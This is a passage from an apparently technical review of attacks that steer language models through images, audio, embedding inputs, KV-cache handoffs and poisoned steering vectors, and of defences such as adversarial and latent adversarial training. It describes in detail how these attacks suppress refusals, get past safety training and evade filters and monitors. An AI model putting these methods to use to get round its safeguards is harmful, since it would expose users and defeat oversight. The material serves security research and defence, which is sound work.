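Pixelating the photo had little effect on the first two models, so a worse picture alone can't explain their refusals. The results for descriptions are harder to interpret, because PrivMark reduced the number of words about protected attributes by 69.4 percent on Qwen2.5-VL, but pixelation alone reduced it by 65.2 percent. In the description test, protecting the photos also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions about them by a fifth to a quarter.

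Some studies measure activations directly, though only along a single direction. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between Qwen3-VL-32B's activations and a refusal direction over the last three prompt tokens. In the late layers, the similarity was highest for harmful requests in text and moderate when the harmful object appeared in a picture. When the attack replaced that object in the picture with something else, the similarity fell almost to the lowest baseline, even though the request still concerned the original object. What a picture shows can therefore strongly affect activations at text positions.

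A harmless image can also shift a model's activations. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with and without a benign image. In all 15 settings, the shift caused by adding the image had a positive cosine with a direction computed from refused and answered text prompts. The paper interprets this as movement from refusal towards compliance. The sign of the cosine doesn't indicate how large the shift was, and these studies don't measure the distance to a target activation.

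### Steering through sound

Ziv and colleagues set their target at the output of the audio encoder, before the language model. They synthesise a recording of a command, such as "Unlock the door", and store the encoder's output for it. Then they search for a single perturbation that, added to any recording, makes the encoder's output point in the same directions. With $A_t$ for the vector at time step $t$ and $B_t$ for the target vector, the loss is

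$$\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(1-\cos(A_t,B_t)\big)$$

The perturbation may change the waveform by at most 0.02 at any point. As with Sabour's images, some input certainly produces the target, in this case the synthetic recording. The difficulty is to get near the target by adding the same small perturbation to thousands of different recordings.

Perturbations optimised for 30,000 steps made Qwen2-Audio-7B transcribe recordings as "Unlock the door" in 92.6 percent of cases, averaged over three collections of speech not used in the optimisation. The rate was 91.5 percent for "I will delete your data" and 72.8 percent for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", counting alternative spellings. Random noise of the same size never produced the target phrases.

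Ziv and colleagues don't report how closely the encoder's outputs matched the target. They measure success by an exact transcript, which shows that the model processed the recording as though it contained the command, but not whether an assistant would carry the command out.

The search never uses the language model, which cuts the memory it needs from 15.5 to 7.8 gigabytes and makes it 3.7 times as fast as optimising through the whole system. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) also limits changes to the waveform, but it optimises for the tokens of a chosen reply rather than for a particular activation.

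*SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's effect at the encoder, but the attack tries to move away from the original recording instead of towards a target. On VideoLLaMA2, which takes both sound and video, it reduced the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for the original and changed recordings to 0.50. This turned 89.1 percent of previously correct answers on one benchmark into wrong ones. Disturbing activations throughout the language model turned only 15.1 percent wrong, or 32.9 percent when the disturbance was restricted to the first ten of its 28 layers.

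Hussain and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.77 decibels for the encoder attack, which means that the distortion had about 1.5 times the energy of the original signal. They describe the distortion as low, based on a comparison of spectrograms, but with this much distortion we can learn little from their result about what barely audible changes can do.

### Attacking a model without its weights

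An attacker who lacks a model's weights can optimise an input on other models and hope that it transfers to the target model. Schaeffer et al. (2024) and Rando et al. (2024) found that image attacks on vision-language models almost never transferred. Even optimising an image against eight models at once hardly helped. This was surprising because adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and text suffixes can transfer between language models.

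In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation that separates data-space attacks, which change the raw input, from representation-space attacks, which change vectors inside the model. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar functions, but that representation-space attacks usually fail to transfer because two models can compute the same function with entirely different internal vectors.

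They prove this for a simple pair of networks. The first represents an input $x$ as a vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ entries and outputs $w^\top\phi(x)$. The second uses

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^\top w$$

for some invertible matrix $Q$. The two outputs are always equal, since $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel, so any change to $x$ has the same effect on both networks. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation changes the first output by $w^\top\delta$ and the second by $w^\top Q\delta$. If $w$ and $\delta$ are both $(1,0)$ and $Q$ is a quarter turn, the first output rises by 1 and the second doesn't change.

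When $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection and $\delta$ is the best attack of its size on the first network, the effect on the second is equally likely to be positive or negative. Relative to the effect on the first, its average size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H=4{,}096$ this is 0.012. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't differ by random rotations, so the experiments are stronger evidence than this number.

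They first trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and different random seeds. Pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on other classifiers as on the ones used to find them. Perturbations added at later layers worked much less well on other classifiers. Those added at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much there.

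For language models, Gupta and colleagues put 80 soft tokens in front of harmful requests and optimised the tokens to produce harmful answers. They tested eight models in three groups, grouped by embedding dimension, and repeated every attack five times. Soft tokens that worked on the model they were optimised on mostly failed to make the others more harmful. The attacks were also unreliable on the original models, with large differences between runs, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation.

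Soft tokens did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets, for up to 800 steps each, and saved intermediate versions, giving 13 models in all. Soft tokens optimised on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the version used to optimise them. For the same texts, the activations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

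They also compared models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions, but it also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. The cosine is more relevant here because CKA ignores rotations, and the proof shows that a rotation alone can stop a representation-space attack from transferring.

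Text suffixes optimised against two vision-language models had success rates ranging from 0 to 100 percent across 14 others. To find out why images transfer less well, Gupta and colleagues compared how different models represent the same 100 pictures. After the projector, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer of the language model, models that shared the same language model represented the pictures similarly again.

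They then skipped the encoder and the projector, and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer, which shows that several language models respond alike to the same vectors. Many vision-language models start from the same few language models, which may be why these vectors transferred when soft tokens had failed to transfer between unrelated models. However, someone who can only upload a picture cannot enter such vectors, and the experiment does not show that one picture can produce them in all of the models.

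Calling image attacks representation-space attacks is also debatable. Gupta and colleagues do so because the language model receives images as vectors. But pixels are raw input that every model shares, and by the paper's proof, a pixel attack would transfer perfectly between two models that computed the same function of the pixels. The failure to transfer must therefore come from differences between encoders and projectors, which could be small for some pairs of models.

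Later results show partial transfer. Xing and colleagues tested their protected photos on seven other models, including commercial ones. In every combination, the photos reduced disclosure by 2.3 to 36.6 percentage points more than random noise of the same size. They also computed steering vectors separately for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which share a language backbone, and found cosine similarities between them above 0.7 at every layer. This fits the idea that models with aligned representations are vulnerable to the same inputs. Making a model omit details may also be easier than making it comply with a harmful request.

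The joint image from *VISOR++* transferred only weakly to other models. Compared with a random image, it lowered the refusal score by 0.7 to 4.8 points on four other open models and had no effect on refusal in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest change on any unseen model was 7.6 points, in GPT-4 Turbo's score for accepting shutdown. These commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. The search for the image used two models, and nobody has shown that using more would strengthen the effect.

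An attack depends less on transferring between models if the target system uses a public encoder. Ziv and colleagues' perturbation requires the weights of Whisper's encoder but not those of the language model behind it. However, they tested it with only one language model. A different encoder would probably remove this advantage. In Hussain and colleagues' comparison, the VideoLLaMA2 attack reduced cosine similarity to 0.50 on its own encoder, while every other pairing of attack and encoder gave at least 0.62.

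## Who can feed continuous vectors into a deployed model?

Few people outside the organisation that runs a model can choose its input vectors freely. Users of a chat service control text, and often pictures or recordings that an encoder converts into vectors. To choose the vectors directly, an attacker usually needs an embedding interface that the operator has enabled, control over part of the serving system, or a copy of the model. Almost all the evidence on steering with continuous vectors comes from laboratories, and there appears to be no public report of anyone doing it to a deployed model.

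Knowing a model's weights is different from being able to change what the deployed model computes. Anyone can download an open model and compute gradients on it, including one that a company also offers through a chat window. An attacker can then search for an input on a private copy and enter it in the company's service.

### Text, pictures and sound

A text-only service accepts only tokens from the vocabulary and puts them inside its template. An attacker can try a published jailbreak without knowing anything about the model, but finding a suffix like Akar's requires the weights of the same model or a closely related one. Akar did not test such suffixes against a commercial service with its own filters.

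Users of services that accept images or audio can also feed in vectors, but only those that the service's encoders can produce. Optimised images shifted the choices of two small models about as much as steering vectors did, but such images transferred poorly to models whose weights the attacker didn't have.

### Servers that accept embeddings

vLLM is open-source software for running language models on a server. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes an option that lets a request contain vectors in place of text. The operator has to switch it on, and the developers advise doing so only for trusted users. Their stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. They don't mention steering.

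How much of the prompt the caller controls depends on which of two interfaces the request uses. The Completions interface adds no chat template, so the caller can supply vectors for the whole prompt, including the system prompt, role markers and closing tokens just before the reply. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem applies to this situation when the model has continuous layers.

The Chat Completions interface wraps the template around the caller's vectors. The caller can put vectors in any message, including the system message, but can't change the template's closing tokens. Akar's soft tokens worked under the same restriction.

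To make a valid request, the caller needs to know how many entries the model's vectors have. Finding vectors with a chosen effect also requires the weights, which are public for an open model. If the operator has privately fine-tuned a public model, an attacker could try optimising the vectors on the public version. Gupta and colleagues found that soft tokens often transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

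vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* describes a separate option that accepts image, video or audio embeddings and passes them directly to the language model, so the caller does not have to find pixels that make the encoder produce the right vectors. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, vectors optimised at this point transferred between vision-language models. This option lets a caller enter such vectors, which a user who can only upload pictures cannot do. For Qwen3-VL, the submitted embeddings also include features called deepstack features, which the model adds to the residual stream in its first few layers. A caller could therefore change some activations beyond the input layer, which is closer to activation steering than to choosing a prompt.

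NVIDIA also supports prompt embeddings. Its *Prompt Embeddings* page recommends them for privacy, caching and custom preprocessing in NIM, its packaged serving software. A proxy between the client and the server turns text into embeddings. NVIDIA's diagram shows clients sending either text or embeddings, though clients cannot choose vectors if the proxy accepts only text. A text filter cannot read a request made of embeddings, and the server may report a prompt length of zero tokens. In Dynamo, another NVIDIA serving system, the front end checks the encoding and size of the embeddings and skips tokenisation, according to Dynamo's own *Prompt Embeddings* page.

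These options add little risk when only engineers who already have the weights can use them. They matter more if an operator opens them to outside customers and expects the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

### The flaws found in vLLM

Embedding interfaces have had security flaws in how the software loads data, but these are unrelated to activations. The most serious is listed in OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, as *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025). It affected vLLM's Completions interface from version 0.10.2 until 0.11.1.

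A sparse tensor saves space by listing only the nonzero numbers and their positions. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses to load tensors, had stopped checking those positions by default. An attacker could submit embeddings as a sparse tensor with a position outside the allotted memory, and vLLM would write there when it expanded the tensor. This could crash the server and might let the attacker run code on it. The vulnerability's severity score was 8.8 out of 10.

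NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists version 0.11.1 as patched. But according to OSV's follow-up advisory, *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026), that version only disabled prompt embeddings by default. A server with the option enabled could still crash until version 0.13.0 added the missing checks.

Two other flaws allowed only crashes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes how prompt embeddings could crash models with a certain position scheme in versions up to 0.24.0. The other flaw, described in OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS with incorrect shape of multimodal embedding inputs* (2026), goes back to version 0.5.5, the first to support image embeddings. Until version 0.11.1, operators could protect themselves only by limiting access to trusted users or by banning all images and audio. They apparently could not accept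 images from the public while refusing embeddings, so servers may have accepted free vectors without their operators intending it.

None of these advisories reports that anyone exploited the flaws.

### Retrieved and compressed text

Some systems look up documents and pass them to the model as vectors. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* lists retrieval pipelines among the intended uses of prompt embeddings on Amazon's AI chips. Fort gives a retrieval system by Borgeaud et al. (2022) as an example and warns that whoever controls the retrieval pipeline gains "an unparalleled level of control" over the model.

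Controlling a retrieval pipeline requires much more access than adding a document to its database. Someone who adds a document chooses its text, and the encoder determines the vectors, just as it does for a picture. An attacker who can overwrite the stored vectors or replace the encoder can choose the vectors freely. Many retrieval systems, however, paste the text they find into the prompt, so the attacker can supply only ordinary tokens.

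Fort's experiments changed vectors at the model's input and did not test a retrieval system. Borgeaud and colleagues' model reads retrieved passages through additional attention layers, so the measured multipliers may not apply to it. A service that stored documents as a few compressed vectors would be closer to Fort's experiments, and a single tampered vector in it could control a long passage of output. There appears to be no documented attack of this kind on a deployed system.

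### Models that pass on their internal states

A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier positions at every layer in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes how serving systems increasingly manage this cache as a separate object, for instance by computing it on one machine and generating the reply on another. Some experimental systems also let one model pass its cache to another instead of writing a message.

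An attacker who can write to a cache can set each layer's entries independently, which is impossible by choosing input vectors. But this requires access to the serving system. *HijackKV* (2026) notes that earlier attacks that flipped bits in a cache or overwrote blocks of it needed system-level access.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, assume an attacker who can observe and change internal states, such as the supplier of a component that transfers caches. They tested four copies of Qwen3-4B that exchanged caches while working as planner, critic, refiner and judge. They ran problems with and without a malicious text and recorded how the text changed the caches. Then they added the main direction of change to the caches in runs without the text.

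On school mathematics problems, this reduced accuracy from 87.0 percent to between 43.4 and 49.6 percent, depending on the handoff. A direction optimised to cause errors reduced it to as little as 2.7 percent. These are the strongest results from a search over layers and strengths, so they show the best a well-placed attacker could achieve. The goal was only to cause wrong answers, which is much easier than producing a chosen behaviour.

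In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs between different models. One model reads the prompt, a trained converter called a mapper translates its cache, and a second model replies from the translated cache, processing almost none of the prompt itself. Baser and colleagues compared these replies with the second model's replies when it reads the prompt directly, in 24 combinations of model pairs, mappers and training data.

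| What the attacker does | Effect of the handoff |
|---|---|
| Sends plain harmful requests | Harmful replies up by as much as 24.6 points; significant increase in 13 of 24 settings |
| Wraps requests in published jailbreak templates | Up by as much as 69.2 points |
| Replaces the reading model with a public version that no longer refuses | Up by 16.3 to 45.4 points in all 24 settings |
| Optimises a suffix with the weights of both models and the mapper | Success on up to 92.5% of requests, compared with 37.5% for an ordinary search on the same replying model |

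The effects varied. Some mappers between two Llama models made the second model safer on plain requests, and the optimised suffix did significantly better than the ordinary search in only 11 settings. Damage to the model's abilities doesn't explain the increases in harmful replies, because mappers that reduced accuracy more didn't produce correspondingly larger increases.

Baser and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. It followed 0.4 percent of planted instructions when it processed the documents itself, and up to 44.2 percent when a smaller model processed them and passed it the cache. Although the attacker only writes text, the transferred cache puts Meta-SecAlign-8B into states that its safety training may not have covered.

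These are laboratory demonstrations, although Baser and colleagues report that companies are beginning to offer such handoffs as a hosted service.

### Steering vectors and soft prompts from other people

A user who downloads a steering vector lets a stranger choose what to add to the model's activations. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts ready-made vectors for several open models, and that the program llama.cpp can apply a downloaded vector with a single option. They tested whether an attacker could hide a jailbreak in such a vector.

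In their scenario, the attacker publishes a steering vector for something harmless, such as writing in lowercase. The package includes the contrasting texts behind the vector, so that a careful user can read them, recompute the vector and try it on harmless prompts. The attacker tampers only with the texts. If $r$ is a direction that suppresses refusal when added, the attacker looks for small edits that maximise

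$$\cos(\tilde v,r)=\frac{\tilde v^\top r}{\|\tilde v\|\,\|r\|}$$

where $\tilde v$ is the vector computed from the edited texts. The search is a version of GCG that swaps tokens for similar ones, such as "write" for "describe", and leaves the phrase requesting the harmless behaviour alone. As in Akar's experiments, the attacker is looking for text that produces chosen activations. The task is easier here because only the average over 20 pairs has to point the right way, and the user then adds that average to the model with a strength that the attacker recommends.

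The search changed an average of about 120 tokens in total across the 40 texts, and at most five in any one text. Aidakhmetov and colleagues put this at 4 to 6 percent of the tokens. They tried four harmless behaviours on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the poisoned vectors, the models gave harmful answers to 20 to 55 percent of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors at the same strength.

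The largest effect was on Llama's lowercase vector. Its cosine with $r$ rose from nearly zero to 0.48, and harmful answers rose from 4 to 55 percent. At that cosine, the part of the vector at right angles to $r$ still has

$$\sqrt{1-0.48^2}\approx0.88$$

of its length, which leaves plenty of room for the advertised behaviour. The poisoned vector actually produced lowercase answers more often than the clean one, 91 percent of the time compared with 83. A user who tested it only on harmless prompts would see nothing wrong. Recomputing the vector would not help either, since it does follow from the published texts. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked a language model to look for tampering, it flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts.

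The attack on Gemma's lowercase vector failed one of the user's checks. Even the clean version of that vector produced lowercase answers only 14 percent of the time, so a user would probably have discarded it. The experiments cover two models and one harmful goal, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues do not report finding a poisoned vector in circulation.

In *Steering in the Shadows*, Xu, Abaimov and colleagues (2025) also consider attackers who have the model's weights or supply part of the system. They report that small, well-aimed changes to activations can grow as the model generates text, shifting traits such as sycophancy while the output stays coherent.

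A shared soft prompt raises a similar problem at the input. The supplier can choose any vectors, and the words nearest to those vectors reveal little about what they do. Khashabi and colleagues describe a discriminatory prompt for ranking job applications, but their example is hypothetical, and there appears to be no documented case of a malicious soft prompt in use.

### Open weights

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can edit its activations or retrain it. Hugging Face already hosts versions of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models with their refusals removed, and Baser and colleagues got their altered reading models there. So an attacker gains little from searching for unusual inputs to a private copy. The search is more useful for preparing text or a picture to enter into someone else's copy.

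| Access | What the attacker can choose | What the attacker must know | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | Tokens inside a template | Nothing for a known jailbreak; weights of the same or a similar model for a search | Suffixes with effects like steering, in small models |
| Image or audio service | Pixels or a waveform | Weights of the encoder, usually of the whole model | Pictures with effects close to a steering vector's |
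| Chat interface with embeddings | Free vectors inside messages | Vector length; weights for a search | Soft tokens that change the language of the answer |
| Completions interface with embeddings | Free vectors at every position | Vector length; weights for a search | Existence theorem for continuous layers |
| Retrieved or compressed vectors | Text, or free vectors with control of the pipeline | Weights for a search | Long forced outputs in single models |
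| Handoffs between models | Text, the reading model or the cache | From nothing to all the weights | More harmful replies and wrong answers |
| Shared steering vectors and soft prompts | Texts or vectors that a user loads | Weights | 20–55% harmful answers with poisoned steering vectors |
| Open weights | Inputs, activations and weights | Nothing further | Removal of refusals by steering or retraining |

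### What success inside the model implies

Fort concludes that feeding data past the tokeniser "opens up a new, broad attack surface". Mishra and colleagues warn that successful steering is not evidence that users can do the same with prompts. The two claims mostly concern different rows of the table.

Fort's claim of a "broad" attack surface fits embedding interfaces and retrieval pipelines that an attacker controls. Fort accepts that users of commercial models normally have access only to tokens. The other example, models that accept images, is less convincing because the encoder restricts which vectors an image can produce. The surface is also narrower in practice than Fort suggests, since current versions of vLLM accept embedding inputs only if the operator enables them.

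Mishra and colleagues focus on text-only services. They agree that steering is a risk when attackers can edit activations, as they can with open weights. Their theorems do not cover images, embeddings or caches.

The two readings do differ on what a steering result suggests about text attacks. Mishra and colleagues' best evidence that the two weaknesses are separate is the specially trained Llama model on which steering usually worked and their text attack, which forces the reply's opening word, never did. But in five of the seven models they tested, the text attack's success rate was within about six percentage points of steering's or slightly above it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 98.1 and 100 percent. The phrase check used to measure these rates overstates the success of both attacks, and not every service lets the user start the reply. Still, a model that steering can easily push past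 its refusals is often vulnerable to text attacks too, even though one weakness does not imply the other.

Mishra and colleagues propose that evaluators report the success of text attacks and internal attacks separately. Handoffs between models complicate this, because a user who can only type may be writing to one model while another replies from translated internal states. A text-only test of the replying model would have missed most of the planted instructions that Meta-SecAlign-8B followed.

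## Can training or filtering close off these inputs?

Filtering can block free vectors completely, because a server that accepts only text gives users no way to enter them. Training can't do that, but it can change how a model responds to unusual activations. Models trained this way resist several automated text attacks but remain vulnerable to fluent prompts written by another language model. Direct steering also succeeded against one of these models that had resisted a simple text attack.

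### What a defence can aim for

A defence might remove the inputs that produce a harmful activation, make those inputs harder to find, or stop the activation from causing harm.

Training can't remove these inputs if the attacker chooses every input vector and the layers are continuous, because the surjectivity theorem holds for any weights. An architecture that normalises after each addition, as BERT does, removes them for almost all targets because it confines activations to a bounded region. But Jiang and Haghtalab point out that a model that can't produce every output isn't necessarily safer, since the missing outputs may all be harmless.

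Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that the theorem does not establish how hard the inputs are to find. They doubt that computation is much of an obstacle in practice, given how many jailbreaks people have found. The attacker may not need much information either, since it can be enough to force the opening words of a compliant reply and let the model generate the rest.

Training can also change the later layers, so that an activation that used to lead to a harmful answer might lead to a refusal. This too has a limit, because the layers above layer $\ell$ are residual blocks like the ones below. The theorem applies to them as well, so for any choice of final activations, some streams at layer $\ell$ produce them. Training can change which streams lead to a harmful word, but such streams always exist if the attacker controls every position. An attacker who controls only some positions, or only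 text, has no such guarantee, and training can help most against these attackers.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

In adversarial training, an inner search looks for a small change to the input that makes the model misbehave. An outer search then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, apply the change to token embeddings. Let $x$ be the embeddings of a harmful request, $\hat y$ a harmful reply and $y$ a refusal. Their method solves

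$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)-\log P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)\Big]$$

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta_i$ is the change to the embedding at position $i$. The inner search takes ten gradient steps. A further term rewards ordinary helpful answers, because a model trained only on the terms above may learn to refuse everything.

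Xhonneux and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to between 0.05 and 0.1 of the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 1.41 times that length apart, which is at least 14 times $\varepsilon$. Unless two tokens have very similar embeddings, the region within $\varepsilon$ of one doesn't contain the other. The training therefore doesn't cover other text or soft tokens like Akar's, which can lie anywhere in embedding space.

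It nevertheless made five small models substantially more resistant to GCG and two other text attacks. It also used 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that runs a GCG search during training.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proposes an explanation for why training on altered embeddings protects against text attacks. For a simplified transformer with linear attention, it derives an upper bound on the damage from jailbreak prompts and shows that this bound falls as the training radius grows. It is less certain that the same reasoning holds for a full language model, although the paper also tests a method based on it on six real models.

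Training on short attack suffixes may protect a model against longer ones. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu et al. (2025) found that the protection extends to suffixes up to quadratically longer than those used in training.

### Training on perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training moves the inner search inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add optimised vectors to the residual stream at four evenly spaced layers:

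$$h_i^{(\ell)}\leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)}+\delta_i^{(\ell)}$$

This is the same edit as activation steering, except that the search chooses a separate vector for each prompt and position. The changes apply only at the prompt's positions, and each layer has its own limit on their norm. The search looks for changes that make a harmful reply more likely, and the weight update then makes a refusal more likely under those changes.

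With this method added to ordinary refusal training and embedding training, the success rate of GCG on Llama-3-8B fell from 19.7 to 0.9 percent, and the success rate of attacks that write the beginning of the reply fell from 48.8 to 6.8 percent. The model's score on the MMLU exam dropped from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak the trained model by hand, and they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

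Training on activations has a clear advantage when nobody knows which input causes the harm. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with hidden passwords that switched on harmful behaviour and trained them to prefer harmless replies, with and without perturbing their activations. A separate reward model scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. With the password present, one model's replies scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary training and 2.7 after training with perturbations. The training never used the password, so a defender with a rough idea of the harmful behaviour can sometimes make a harmful state safer without finding the input that produces it.

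*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) finds that an effective intervention should cover a window of positions at the end of the input and avoid very late layers. Its experiments use language models as classifiers, so they don't show whether this holds when models generate free text.

### Ordinary prompts that still work

The results from 2024 now look too optimistic. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested several kinds of adversarial training on 100 harmful requests. One of their attacks, called inpainting, starts with a harmful reply and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to write a prompt that would plausibly come before it. Another, best-of-N, tries many random variations of the request. The table gives success rates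 on Llama-3-8B:

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent perturbations | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainted prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Inpainted prompts and embedding perturbations | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

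*MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with text attacks. The last row is Hu and colleagues' own method, distributional adversarial training.

The two middle columns show two separate weaknesses. Perturbing embeddings protects the model against random variations of a request it has trained on, but not against a fluent prompt that approaches the subject differently. Training on many fluent prompts protects against the second kind of input but not the first. A larger radius alone doesn't close the gap. When Hu and colleagues removed the norm limit on embedding perturbations, so that only the number of steps restricted the search, inpainting still succeeded 88 percent of the time.

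More varied training prompts helped. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of inpainted prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting fell from 54 to 22 percent. The training and test requests came from different collections, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. But the training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the attack, so an attack that finds fluent prompts in some other way might do better.

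The protection also made models less helpful. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the original Llama model scored 66.0 percent, while the versions trained with embedding perturbations scored 46.4 percent, with or without the inpainted prompts. MMLU scores barely changed, so the training made these models more reluctant to answer but not noticeably less knowledgeable.

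All five attacks use text. The comparison therefore doesn't measure resistance to soft tokens or steering.

### A forced opening against steering

The Llama-3-8B that Mishra and colleagues tested had undergone latent adversarial training. On 572 harmful requests, this training cut the success rate of the forced opening from 92.8 percent to zero, but their steering still worked on 91.0 percent, as measured by the phrase check.

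Two differences may explain why a model trained on perturbed activations is still so easy to steer. The training perturbs only prompt positions, whereas Mishra and colleagues also steer every token of the reply. A steering vector can also be longer than the norm limit used in training. Neither paper measures the effect of each difference separately. One could do so by steering only the prompt positions at several strengths and then repeating the test with the reply included.

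The zero is easier to interpret than the 91.0 percent. It means every reply to the forced opening contained a listed refusal phrase. A reply can refuse and still give away something harmful, but 572 refusals in a row are good evidence that this attack no longer works. Hu and colleagues' inpainting results make clear that this finding doesn't extend to text attacks in general.

With steering, about 520 replies contained no listed phrase, but some of these may be harmless. Steering may be especially likely to produce nonsense in a model whose training has changed how it responds to such edits. If the two judges differed as much as they did in Akar's steering tests on Gemma-2-2B (50.0 versus 81.8 percent), steering would have succeeded on about 56 percent of requests, still far above zero.

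*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) compared several judges' verdicts with known safety labels and found that matching replies against lists of phrases overstated attack success under complex attacks. The HarmBench classifier agreed best with the labels. Sheshadri and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-4o and estimated from reading replies that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful may have failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language models used as judges do not measure robustness reliably. Reading even 50 of the steered replies would therefore help more than adding another automatic score.

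### Restricting what the model accepts

A server that accepts only token IDs blocks free vectors and vectors near the vocabulary, so users can produce only the activations that text can produce. But operators then lose the features they enable embedding inputs for, such as caching, private preprocessing and learned soft prompts. The server also still accepts suffixes like Akar's, because they consist of ordinary tokens.

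An operator who needs embedding inputs could reject vectors above some length $B$. The first $\ell$ layers can move the stream at a position by at most $C_\ell$, so the check puts every target with

$$\|t\|>B+C_\ell$$

out of reach at that position. Jiang and Haghtalab note that targets in directions to which the model barely responds may require very long or highly unusual input vectors, and a length limit would stop some of these attacks. But many useful targets probably lie within the limit.

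The check is weaker still if the attacker wants to influence later positions, such as the closing tokens of a chat template. The model normalises each vector before the first attention layer, so with RMSNorm, making a vector ten times shorter hardly changes what that layer passes to other positions. The shorter vector is smaller relative to what the layers add to it, though, so later layers may respond differently. An attacker would have to repeat the search under the limit but would still have thousands of adjustable numbers per vector.

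A stricter check rejects vectors that lie too far from every token embedding. This still allows a small ball of vectors around each embedding, and each ball, however small, has as many dimensions as the whole space. Xhonneux and colleagues train models against perturbations that fit inside such balls, which makes sense only if some of those perturbations can push a model towards harmful replies.

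For gpt-oss-120b, comparing one vector with all 201,088 token embeddings takes about 580 million multiplications, roughly as many as the model uses to score its vocabulary for one output token. Rejecting vectors that lie far from every embedding would also block legitimate soft prompts and compressed documents that use such vectors. Checking only which token is nearest would be easier to evade, since Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts performed their task even though their nearest tokens formed unrelated text.

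For vectors that come from images, an operator can process the picture before the encoder receives it, for instance by blurring, shrinking or compressing it. If $P$ is this step and $F$ is the map from pictures to activations, the reachable set becomes

$$\{F(P(x)) : x\in X\}$$

which is never larger than before if $P$ always returns a valid picture. It may still contain the attacker's target. If the step is fixed and the attacker knows it, it amounts to another layer in front of the encoder, and the attacker can include it in the search.

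The earlier example with two grey pixels shows why shrinking the set may give little protection. Brightening both pixels by 0.05 raises the first activation entry by 1. Replacing each pixel with the average of the two leaves this change intact, because averaging removes only differences between the pixels, which hardly affected the activations. In a real encoder, some of the most effective changes could depend on fine detail, and blurring would help more against those. But the model would also lose fine detail in harmless pictures, including small print.

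Operators can also filter the finished reply. Jiang and Haghtalab contrast safety training with output filtering, and take surjectivity as evidence that training is not enough on its own. An output filter applies whether a harmful reply came from text, a soft token or an edited activation. It leaves the reachable set unchanged, adds delay, and wastes the compute used to generate the replies it rejects. Someone running their own copy of the model can leave the filter out. Monitors that read a model's activations can also be attacked.

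### Embedding attacks as stress tests

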